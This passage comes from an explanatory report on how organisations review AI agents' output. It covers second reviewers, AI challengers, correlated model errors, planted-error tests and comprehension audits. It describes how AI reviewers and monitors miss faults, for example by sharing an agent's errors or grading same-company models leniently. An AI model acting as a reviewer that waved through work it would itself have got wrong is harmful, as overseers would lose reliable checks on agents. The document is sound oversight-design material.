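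The two reviewers can also miss more than 9% of faults without relaxing, if both start from the agent's account. Suppose that anyone who relies on the agent's summary will miss 20 of every 100 faults, like the slow first visits in the example of the faster app. Each reviewer misses those 20 and another 10 of the remaining 80, which still makes 30. Both miss the same 20 and about one of the other 80 (80 × (10/80)²), so about 21 of the 100 faults get past both reviewers.

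| Reviewers | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful reviewers, independent | 30% | 9% |
| Two careful reviewers who share the agent's framing | 30% | 21% |
| Two who relax because of each other | 60% | 36% |

Adding a third reviewer with the same framing would lower the 21% only to about 20%. Giving the second reviewer the original request instead of the agent's summary could lower it much further.

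These figures assume that one objection is enough to stop an output. If both reviewers have to object, they stop a fault only when both notice it, and even careful, independent reviewers would let through 51% of faults (1 − 0.7²). If the first reviewer can overrule the second, adding the second helps only if the first is willing to listen.

Letting either reviewer stop an output also sends back more sound work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and each reviewer catches 70% of the faults and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound outputs. One reviewer catches 14 faults and wrongly rejects 49 sound outputs. Two independent reviewers catch about 18 and wrongly reject about 96. Catching four more faults justifies rejecting 47 more sound outputs if a missed fault can delete customer records, but not if the usual fault is a misaligned button.

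### Whether two people watch better than one

Psychologists have tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. In her report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 144 students, in which 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They used the same flight simulation as in her other experiments, with an automated aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, a "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons, while a "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems.

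On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. Participants missed about 31% of the events, so if both members of a pair had watched independently and as well as someone working alone, the pair should have overlooked only about 0.6 of the six.

The published version, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reaches the same conclusion. With only 48 pairs spread over several training conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a fall from 1.85 to 0.6. A companion study at NASA found that automation bias persisted in crews of real pilots, though the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

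The researchers also tried three simpler remedies. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced only one kind. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they overlooked just as many events that the aid had not announced. A challenger who only checks what the agent reported could also miss problems that the agent did not report.

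One reason pairs disappoint is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured it in people who had to cross-check an automated process while doing other tasks. Participants who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined result was no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

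### Hiding the first verdict

Second reviewers may also put in less effort because they can see what the first reviewer decided. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team.

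In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, and working in pairs did not make people less careful. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

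In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw scripted marks that they thought came from their partner. The marks were correct until the last quarter of the session, when they stopped appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Yet seeing the marks did not clearly reduce how many targets they found. In the last quarter, they found an average of 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone.

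In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, participants also had other tasks to do, and second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's decisions checked much less and found fewer defects. People who review agents' work usually have other tasks too, so hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer is safer. The only drawback is that the two reviewers will occasionally make the same comment.

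A blind second reviewer can still see everything the agent wrote, though, so they too should write down their requirements before opening it.

### Arguing a case one doesn't believe

A devil's advocate tries to change how a group thinks about a decision, not just check it a second time. Management researchers have compared this approach with dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates two plans built on opposite assumptions, and with seeking consensus. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared all three among middle managers working on strategic plans. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better decisions than consensus did.

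Another common comparison is with the "expert approach", in which decision-makers receive an expert's recommendation and nobody has the job of attacking it. A reviewer with an agent's report is in a similar position. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk favoured devil's advocacy over the expert approach. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk later concluded from more than 20 years of research that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve on the expert approach.

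In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans. These studies mostly judged the quality of plans, so they provide little evidence of how many concrete errors a devil's advocate would find in an agent's code.

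The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned dissenter can replace a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes Nemeth's account of an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant favoured a low amount and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but were written in advance by the researchers. Two of these people agreed with the participant. For some participants, a third person argued for a high amount out of conviction, and for others that person made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

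The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) counted and rated the solutions participants proposed, and told some of them what the devil's advocate really believed. Sincere dissent produced better results than assigned dissent, whether or not participants knew the advocate's true opinion.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending to disagree, because that person, unlike a sincere dissenter, has no position to defend or change their mind about. Nemeth also argues that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, so even a mistaken dissenter can free others to think for themselves.

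The two lines of research are compatible. Sincere dissent does better than devil's advocacy, which does better than no organised challenge. A manager could therefore ask privately whether anyone has doubts about an output and give the job of challenging it to someone who does. If nobody has doubts, an assigned challenger is still worth trying.

Sincerity probably also matters less when a test can settle the objection. Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, which depend on how seriously people take the speaker. But if someone says, "The chatbot may have seen these requests before, so send it new ones," the suggestion is equally useful whether or not the speaker believes it, because Lindqvist can send new requests and look at the answers.

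### What AI challengers catch

An AI challenger costs little to run, is available at any hour and isn't held back, as a person might be, by fear of annoying a colleague. The FRC's guidance for auditors already lists "critic" among the roles a language model can play within an agent, alongside researcher and writer. It adds that one model often plays several of these roles in turn. The critic may then be the same model that wrote the work, given different instructions.

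*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI reviewers raise the same problems as human reviewers. The researchers took 184 pull requests and turned the human reviewers' comments into 234 tests, each of which fails until someone fixes the problem. Four AI tools then reviewed the same pull requests, a coding agent revised the code based on each tool's comments, and the researchers reran the tests.

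Individually, the four tools fixed between 20% and 32% of the problems this way, and together they fixed 41.5%. If their misses had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 69%. Some of the gap may be due to problems that are hard for every reviewer, or to tests that accepted only the particular fix the human had wanted. The problems came from human reviewers' comments, so humans score 100% by definition and the result doesn't measure whether humans or tools are better at reviewing.

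The tools also found things the humans had not mentioned. Two of the researchers inspected 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% of them useful. An AI challenger may therefore be more useful alongside human reviewers, where it can raise different points, than in place of one.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects that had introduced bugs developers later found and fixed. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. All four models in the study found more when they criticised and revised their own reviews before submitting them. With this extra step, two of the best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found nearly half of the most severe bugs. The strongest models available at the end of 2026 are well ahead of these four and would probably find more.

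Useful comments were a poor sign that a tool would find the bug. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8% of the known bugs. A team that chooses a challenger by how sensible its comments sound could easily choose one that misses most bugs.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Every pull request in both benchmarks contained a known problem, so neither measures how often an AI challenger would object to sound work. The same team's earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) found that reviewers designed to catch every hidden issue also raised more false alarms. A tool that lists 20 possible problems for each output could bring back the approval fatigue it was meant to reduce.

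In real projects, much of what AI reviewers write appears to be noise. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that developers closed without merging after an AI-only review. For 60% of them, no more than 30% of the review content was useful. Across all 3,109 pull requests in the study, developers merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only humans had reviewed. Projects may leave their least important pull requests to AI reviewers, so the reviews may not have caused this difference.

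### Errors the challenger shares with the agent

An AI challenger may also fail to object because it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

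When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. A challenger chosen because it is the best model available could make many of the same mistakes that an agent built on the second-best model still makes, and so miss them.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same when two kinds of AI judge scored work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of a specialised decision model's confident errors, even when given instructions designed to prevent some of them. The overlap persisted with each vendor's more capable models. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, but using a judge with a different design clearly did not guarantee a different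 result.

When an AI reviews an agent's code, it is usually part of the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received an AI review. The same product had written and reviewed the code in 84% of them, and in about 96% for Copilot. This may be less of a problem than it appears, because one product can use several models and the study did not measure how many faults the reviews caught. But convenience is a poor reason to choose a challenger, and a vendor that sells both tools has some interest in its reviewer not exposing faults in its agent's code.

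A model from another company is a sensible first choice of challenger. It may also help to withhold the agent's summary and to ask the challenger for a different approach to the task instead of an opinion on the existing one. The agent in Anthropic's trial with the farming data made the same choices in 91% of runs, so a second copy would have had little reason to question them. Telling the challenger to run the analysis with the other measure of productivity would have shown whether the choice of measure mattered. For code, the challenger can write a test that fails, and a person can confirm the failure regardless of which model wrote the test.

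### Relaxing behind the machine

Even a good AI challenger can make the person working with it less careful. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had people search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, according to Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023).

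A drop of that size could cancel out the challenger's contribution. Suppose an AI challenger catches a third of faults and a careful person catches 70% of the rest. Together they miss 0.67 × 0.3, or 20%. If the person's catch rate falls in the same proportion as in the robot experiment, from 70% to 55%, the two miss 0.67 × 0.45, or 30%, the same share the person would have missed without the AI. People might relax less with a tool that catches only a third of faults, since they would see it fail more often. The software can reduce the risk by hiding the AI's findings until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.

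### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the other duties for the listed high-risk uses, this rule will apply from December 2027.

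Both people have to confirm the match, so either can stop a wrong identification. By the earlier calculation, this is the right rule for combining two verdicts when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. However, the Act's introductory text allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and accepts automatic log entries as enough of a record of the two checks. It is also unclear whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first one's answer.

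Two officers could therefore comply by looking at the same pair of photographs, with the system's suggestion on the screen, and pressing "confirm" one after the other. Both would start from the system's suggestion, and the second might rely on the first officer's decision. A police force could go further by showing the second officer several similar faces without indicating which one the system selected.

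However, EU or national law can waive the requirement for two people as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a mistaken match can do the most harm.

### Keeping the role from becoming a ritual

Any of these arrangements can turn into a routine in which the challenger raises a standard doubt and the reviewer gives a standard reply. The organisation may then be worse off, because everyone can point to the challenge as a reason not to worry. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate joined group discussions between senior and junior members. Some juniors felt less alone with a minority opinion, but seniors found the AI less useful over time. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using such a devil's advocate to question explanations of AI decisions. It cites an earlier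 experiment in which groups found one helpful, but perceived helpfulness is weak evidence that a group catches more errors.

Rotation is one common suggestion. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that banks designate a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors in the verification of AI outputs. Coney also suggests moving reviews between teams and periodically bringing in outside experts, who lack "the familiarity that breeds complacency". The article doesn't report that any bank has adopted these recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues also call for rotation policies to protect reviewers' attention.

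Weekly rotation is plausible, since reviewers on GitHub approved more agent-written code as they gained experience with it. But someone who has the job for only a week may never learn the product well enough to find its subtle faults, and colleagues may rely on that person to look for problems. None of the experiments described here tested rotation. For specialised work, a term of a few months with a handover may be a better compromise.

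A challenger who can only comment depends on the reviewer's goodwill, and a busy reviewer might not reply until after the release. With the right to hold an output for one working day, the challenger can insist on a test before release. A manager who overrides the delay should have to do so in writing. This right is also untested for agents' work, and a day's delay on a security fix could do more harm than the fault the challenger suspects. Urgent fixes therefore need a shorter limit or a check immediately after release.

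Recording outcomes has somewhat better support. In the 2018 monitoring experiment, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore people's effort and make the second person worthwhile. An organisation can do something similar by recording who raised each objection, how the reviewer answered it and whether the objection later proved right. It should also record how much sound work the challenger delayed. But the experiment was short, so it can't show whether feedback would still motivate someone after a year.

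Such a log can also help show whether the role has become a formality, but it isn't enough on its own. If a challenger has raised 50 objections and none has changed a decision, the agent's work may be excellent, the reviewers may be ignoring good objections, or the challenger may be objecting only because the job requires it. As with acceptance records, an objection is uninformative if it would fit any other output. To find out what the challenger overlooks, the organisation would need to include some outputs with faults it already knows about.

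## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Suppose reviewers accept 98% of an agent's 1,000 outputs, and the 20 they reject are all faulty. With that same acceptance rate, they could have caught every faulty output, if the agent produced only 20, or missed 80, if it produced 100.

A change in the acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate rises from 98% to 99%, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or reviewers may be catching half as many. To find out which, an organisation needs evidence about the outputs that reviewers accepted.

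### What reviewers' behaviour shows

Software can record how long a reviewer spends on an output relative to its size. Very short times are a useful warning, since someone who approves 2,000 changed lines after 40 seconds has not read them. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the file open. Size is also only a rough guide to the effort a review takes. A program may have generated most of the lines, while a single changed line in a payment rule can take an hour to check.

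A fast review can look successful even when it misses errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One compares it with company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A manager who judges only by time would prefer the second analyst, whose brief still contains both errors.

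Checking less can be sensible if the agent really has improved, but not if the reviewer only believes it has. Lijo tested the effect of such a false belief, using an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Someone measuring only review times would have seen the work get faster but not the missed errors. People may react less sharply than the model did.

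A falling rejection rate has the same weakness as a high acceptance rate. It is more informative if the organisation assigns outputs to reviewers at random, because a better agent then can't explain why one reviewer's rejection rate falls while colleagues' rates stay level. The reviewer may have stopped rejecting sound work, though, so someone has to check what they accepted.

Specific requests for more evidence are a better sign of attention than generic ones. A reviewer who asks "How long does a first visit take?" has thought about the task, while "please add tests" could be written on any pull request. But requests should become rarer if the agent learns to supply the evidence without being asked, even if reviewers are just as attentive.

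Tracking only whether a review took place can miss a decline in how much reviewers comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed pull requests in 2,135 public repositories from organisations that develop AI. Among pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that a human reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. On pull requests that did show AI use, they fell to 36% of that level.

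Even so, the fall doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before, spread over more lines. Bodkin and colleagues treat these figures as a guide to where to look more closely, and warn that stable figures aren't evidence of understanding either.

### Reviewing a random sample again

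A second reviewer can examine a random sample of the outputs that the first reviewer accepted. In the opening example, a sample of 200 from the 980 accepted outputs would contain no faulty ones if the agent had produced only the 20 that reviewers caught, and about 16 if it had produced 100. Finding 16 would suggest that roughly 80 of the 980 are faulty. Adding the 20 that reviewers caught gives about 100 faulty outputs and a miss rate of 80%.

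Second reviewers also miss faults, which can make the estimated miss rate too low. A second reviewer who caught only half of the remaining faults would find eight, giving an estimate of about two thirds. Second reviewers therefore need more time than the first reviewer had, and should work from the original request without knowing the first verdict. Including some outputs that the first reviewer rejected helps to hide that verdict, and shows how much sound work reviewers reject.

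Repeat review takes a lot of time when faults are rare. If one in 200 accepted outputs is faulty, a sample of 200 will contain no faults 37% of the time. Lijo calculates how many fault-free results would justify dropping the checks altogether. Suppose that finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that reviewers miss takes 600. Checking is no longer worthwhile when the share of faulty outputs falls below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the agent is below that level, an organisation would need to audit 352 outputs and find no faults.

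### How to plant errors

Planted errors measure the miss rate more directly, because the organisation knows where the errors are. Anthropic ran such a test with paid testers, and 86% of them approved a dangerous command. Planting errors regularly in a real review queue takes more preparation.

The organisation first needs realistic faults, and errors that got past its own reviewers are probably the best source. Invented faults may turn out not to be faults. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 errors it had planted in scientific papers and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. Two people who know the subject should therefore agree on each fault before anyone uses it.

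A reviewer's score depends largely on how hard the faults are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on errors that ranged from subtle to blatant, and nearly all the systems caught more of the blatant ones. An organisation should report results for easy and hard faults separately, and keep the mix constant to compare one month with another.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the missed errors by deleting information. People might do better, but an omission leaves nothing on the page for them to object to either.

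An error planted in an agent's work has to be consistent with the agent's summary. If someone edits the code by hand and leaves the summary unchanged, a mismatch between them can give the error away. In the app that stores pages for reuse, a realistic error would be failing to refresh a stored page after someone edits it. The agent could still truthfully report in its summary that all 40 tests pass.

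Planting errors more often gives results sooner, but takes up more of the reviewers' time and makes the queue less like ordinary work. If one output in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer who sees 50 outputs a day will encounter one every two days on average.

A planted error must never take effect. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted errors, and the software should block anything on that list from being merged, sent or run, whatever the reviewer decides. After the reviewer decides, the software can reveal the error and substitute the correct version. If the planted error is a request to run a command, the software should return a made-up result without running it. The organisation should test this block with a harmless error before relying on it.

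Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, roughly how often and who sees the results, but not which outputs contain the errors. If they discover a secret test, they may stop trusting the people who run it. Telling them also gives them a reason to check carefully, which is part of the purpose of planting errors.

### How much a score can show

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, but so few errors leave a wide margin of uncertainty. With x as the observed rate, n as the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is:

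(x + z²/2n ± z × √(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For x = 0.7 and n = 20, this comes to 0.668 ± 0.187, so the reviewer's true catch rate for such faults could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If a colleague catches 17 of 20, that doesn't show that the colleague is a better reviewer.

With 70 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60–78%. One reviewer who gets a planted error every two days would need 200 working days to reach 100, but a team of ten would need 20. Planted errors are therefore more useful for judging a team's review process than for ranking individuals.

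Leigh Coney, the consultant who recommended a weekly "AI skeptic", also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output. According to American Banker, Coney sees high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency.

### What airports have learned

Airport security has long used planted errors. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener should flag it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for this. Screeners get no warning before a planted image appears, but a message afterwards tells them whether they caught it. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. Systems that show images of entire pre-recorded bags should have enough of them that a screener does not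 see the same one twice within 12 months.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted images on average. When 51 of the airport's screeners then rated a sample of 600 planted images, they considered 34% unrealistic. In earlier interviews, other screeners had mentioned a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide one. Such images are probably easier to spot than real threats, so screeners probably catch less than 88% of real threats. However, screeners who do well on planted images also tend to do well in a certification test, so the scores are still useful for comparing screeners.

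Undercover tests in the United States had much worse results. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers posing as passengers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past security in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Two years later, the failure rate was reportedly about 80% (Fortune, 2017). These figures aren't directly comparable with the European 88%, partly because undercover testers can also exploit weak equipment and procedures. Similarly, a high score on planted errors shows only that reviewers can spot those errors, and other parts of the process may still fail.

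Planting errors also makes faults seem more common, which can make people better at finding them. In one of the experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 81 students searched for two rare letters, and the researchers planted extra examples, 80% of them of one letter. For that letter, the share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, the improvement was too small to be reliable. In another experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. If the same is true of reviewers, an organisation that plants only crashes may get reviewers who are better at finding crashes but not leaked passwords.

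This effect complicates the measurement. If 0.5% of an agent's outputs are faulty and the organisation plants errors in another 1%, reviewers meet about three times as many faults as before. Their catch rate may fall again when the planting stops, so one month of testing could overstate their catch rate for the rest of the year.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. The audits are meant for companies that develop advanced AI, where AI already writes most of the code. The proposal quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

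An audit would work like this:

1. Independent auditors learn how the company's systems work and follow its research.
2. They choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a drop in review comments.
3. They study the code, results and records before telling the team.
4. The team gets short notice of a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, similar to an oral exam. Its members can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.
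5. The auditors decide on a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal.
6. After a failure, the company cannot release anything that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands it. Repeated failures can cost the unit its permission to release anything.

At least one person on the team must be able to explain each important part of the work. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

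Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of what an audit could detect. A team has built software that ranks trained models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well, but when the auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead wrongly answers that the software leaves it out. The code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Someone had reviewed every change, and all the automated checks had passed.

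The audits would not catch every fault, because they test whether people know enough to review the work properly, and a team can understand its work and still make a bad decision. In another invented example, an engineer discards an unusual test result without good justification, and the team still passes because the engineer can explain what happened and admits the weakness.

If a share f of a company's work would fail an audit, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. For a 90% chance, the company would need nine audits if a quarter of its work would fail, 22 if a tenth would, and 45 if a twentieth would. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but much less likely to find a single team that has lost track of its code.

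Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company, with no binding consequences. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, not counting training the auditors or giving them access. That seems reasonable for a change to how a company trains its models, but far too much for a new menu in an app. For ordinary software, a colleague could spend ten minutes asking a reviewer to explain, without the agent's help, a change they recently accepted.

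If the pilot found few gaps, staff may understand their work, or the audit may be too easy. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not show which. One way to find out would be to give the same exam to people who had read only the agent's summary. If they passed too, the questions would be too easy.

### Auditing acceptance records

An organisation that keeps acceptance records can check whether they are true. An auditor picks some at random, including the one-line ones, and tries to repeat the checks they describe. For Lindqvist's chatbot report, the auditor could reread 20 of the 100 answers on the attached list and confirm in the server's log that build 412 produced them. The auditor has to use the version named in the record, because a later one may behave differently even if the record is true.

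A check that gives a different result when repeated is a more serious problem than a record too vague for anyone to repeat the check. If this happens with three of 30 records, the rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3–26%. That justifies looking at more records, but the interval is too wide to establish how common the problem is.

The auditor should also compare the reviewer's reasons with the agent's text. Software can highlight shared phrases, but a close match is weak evidence of carelessness, because the agent's explanation may be correct. A more useful check is whether the reasons include something the agent did not supply, such as a measurement, an extra case the reviewer tried or a fact about local users. If they don't, the auditor can ask the reviewer what they did.

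Lindqvist might have done everything the record lists and still missed a fault. A random sample of records should therefore be combined with a look at the records for errors that reviewers are known to have missed. Coney similarly recommends analysing why errors got past reviewers. If the stated check could never have found the fault, reviewers need a different check rather than a more careful repeat of the old one.

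### Surveillance, recognisable tests and targets

Records of review times and planted-error results can easily become a file on each employee. Coney suggests that banks share the results of planted errors anonymously with the whole team. But if nobody sees individual results, nobody can help a reviewer who keeps missing the same kind of fault. A compromise is to show individual results only to the reviewer and a trainer, and give managers the team's figures. The comprehension audit proposal also rules out disciplinary action or worse performance reviews for people who take part.

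Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test. At airports, a badly placed gun can reveal it. With an agent's work, the clue might be a missing session log, an odd time stamp or a fault that a colleague mentioned last week. An organisation can check for this by occasionally asking reviewers, before it reveals the planted errors, to guess which outputs contained them. If they guess better than chance from clues other than the fault itself, their catch rate is probably higher than it would be for real errors. Retiring each fault after a few uses should help.

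Targets create a different problem, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors can reject anything doubtful. The organisation therefore also has to count the sound work that reviewers send back. It should not let people run the test if their own performance is judged by the score. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes covert tests that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran at airport checkpoints. In 2015 the TSA found that results from one of its programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were "likely higher than actual" performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

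Missing results can also mislead. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no planted-image results in the 2013 financial year. The TSA blamed new machines and software problems. An average that leaves out those airports may not represent the whole country.

### What to do with the results

An organisation should decide before the test how many escaped errors it can tolerate. Suppose the limit is five per 1,000 outputs, and repeat reviews suggest that 2% of outputs are faulty. Reviewers can then miss at most a quarter of the faults. If they miss six of 20 planted errors, the interval for the miss rate is about 15–52%, which is too wide to show whether they are within the limit, so the organisation should plant more. If they miss 45 of 100, the interval is about 36–55%. Even the lower end is well above a quarter, so the organisation should act. When a single error could do irreversible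 damage, it is safer to let the agent continue only if the whole interval is below the limit.

The limit should apply to escaped errors, not to the miss rate alone. In Lijo's model, with the costs given earlier, a reviewer who checks exactly as much as is worthwhile would miss about 8% of faults when 10% of outputs are faulty, and about 42% when 2% are. The number of escaped errors is the same in both cases. A rising miss rate can therefore be acceptable if the agent has improved enough.

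What to change depends on where the misses occur:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss one kind of fault even when they are fresh and have enough time | Retrain them on that kind of fault, then test them with new examples |
| Reviewers catch fewer faults late in a session or on busy days | Give each reviewer fewer outputs, or more breaks |
| Escaped errors stay above the limit after training and with a lighter workload | Withdraw the agent from that kind of work |

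Under EU rules quoted by CASRA (2018), an aviation security research centre, airport cabin baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. Code reviewers do a different job, so 20 minutes may be the wrong limit for them. An organisation can find a better limit by comparing the share of errors its reviewers catch at different points in a session.

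Withdrawal can be partial. An agent that fails on payments may still be safe to use for drafts, or for changes that are easy to undo. More errors can also get through because the agent has become worse. If a new version raises the share of faulty outputs from 2% to 6%, reviewers who still miss a quarter of them will let through 15 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of five. The organisation should then go back to the old version before it retrains any reviewers.
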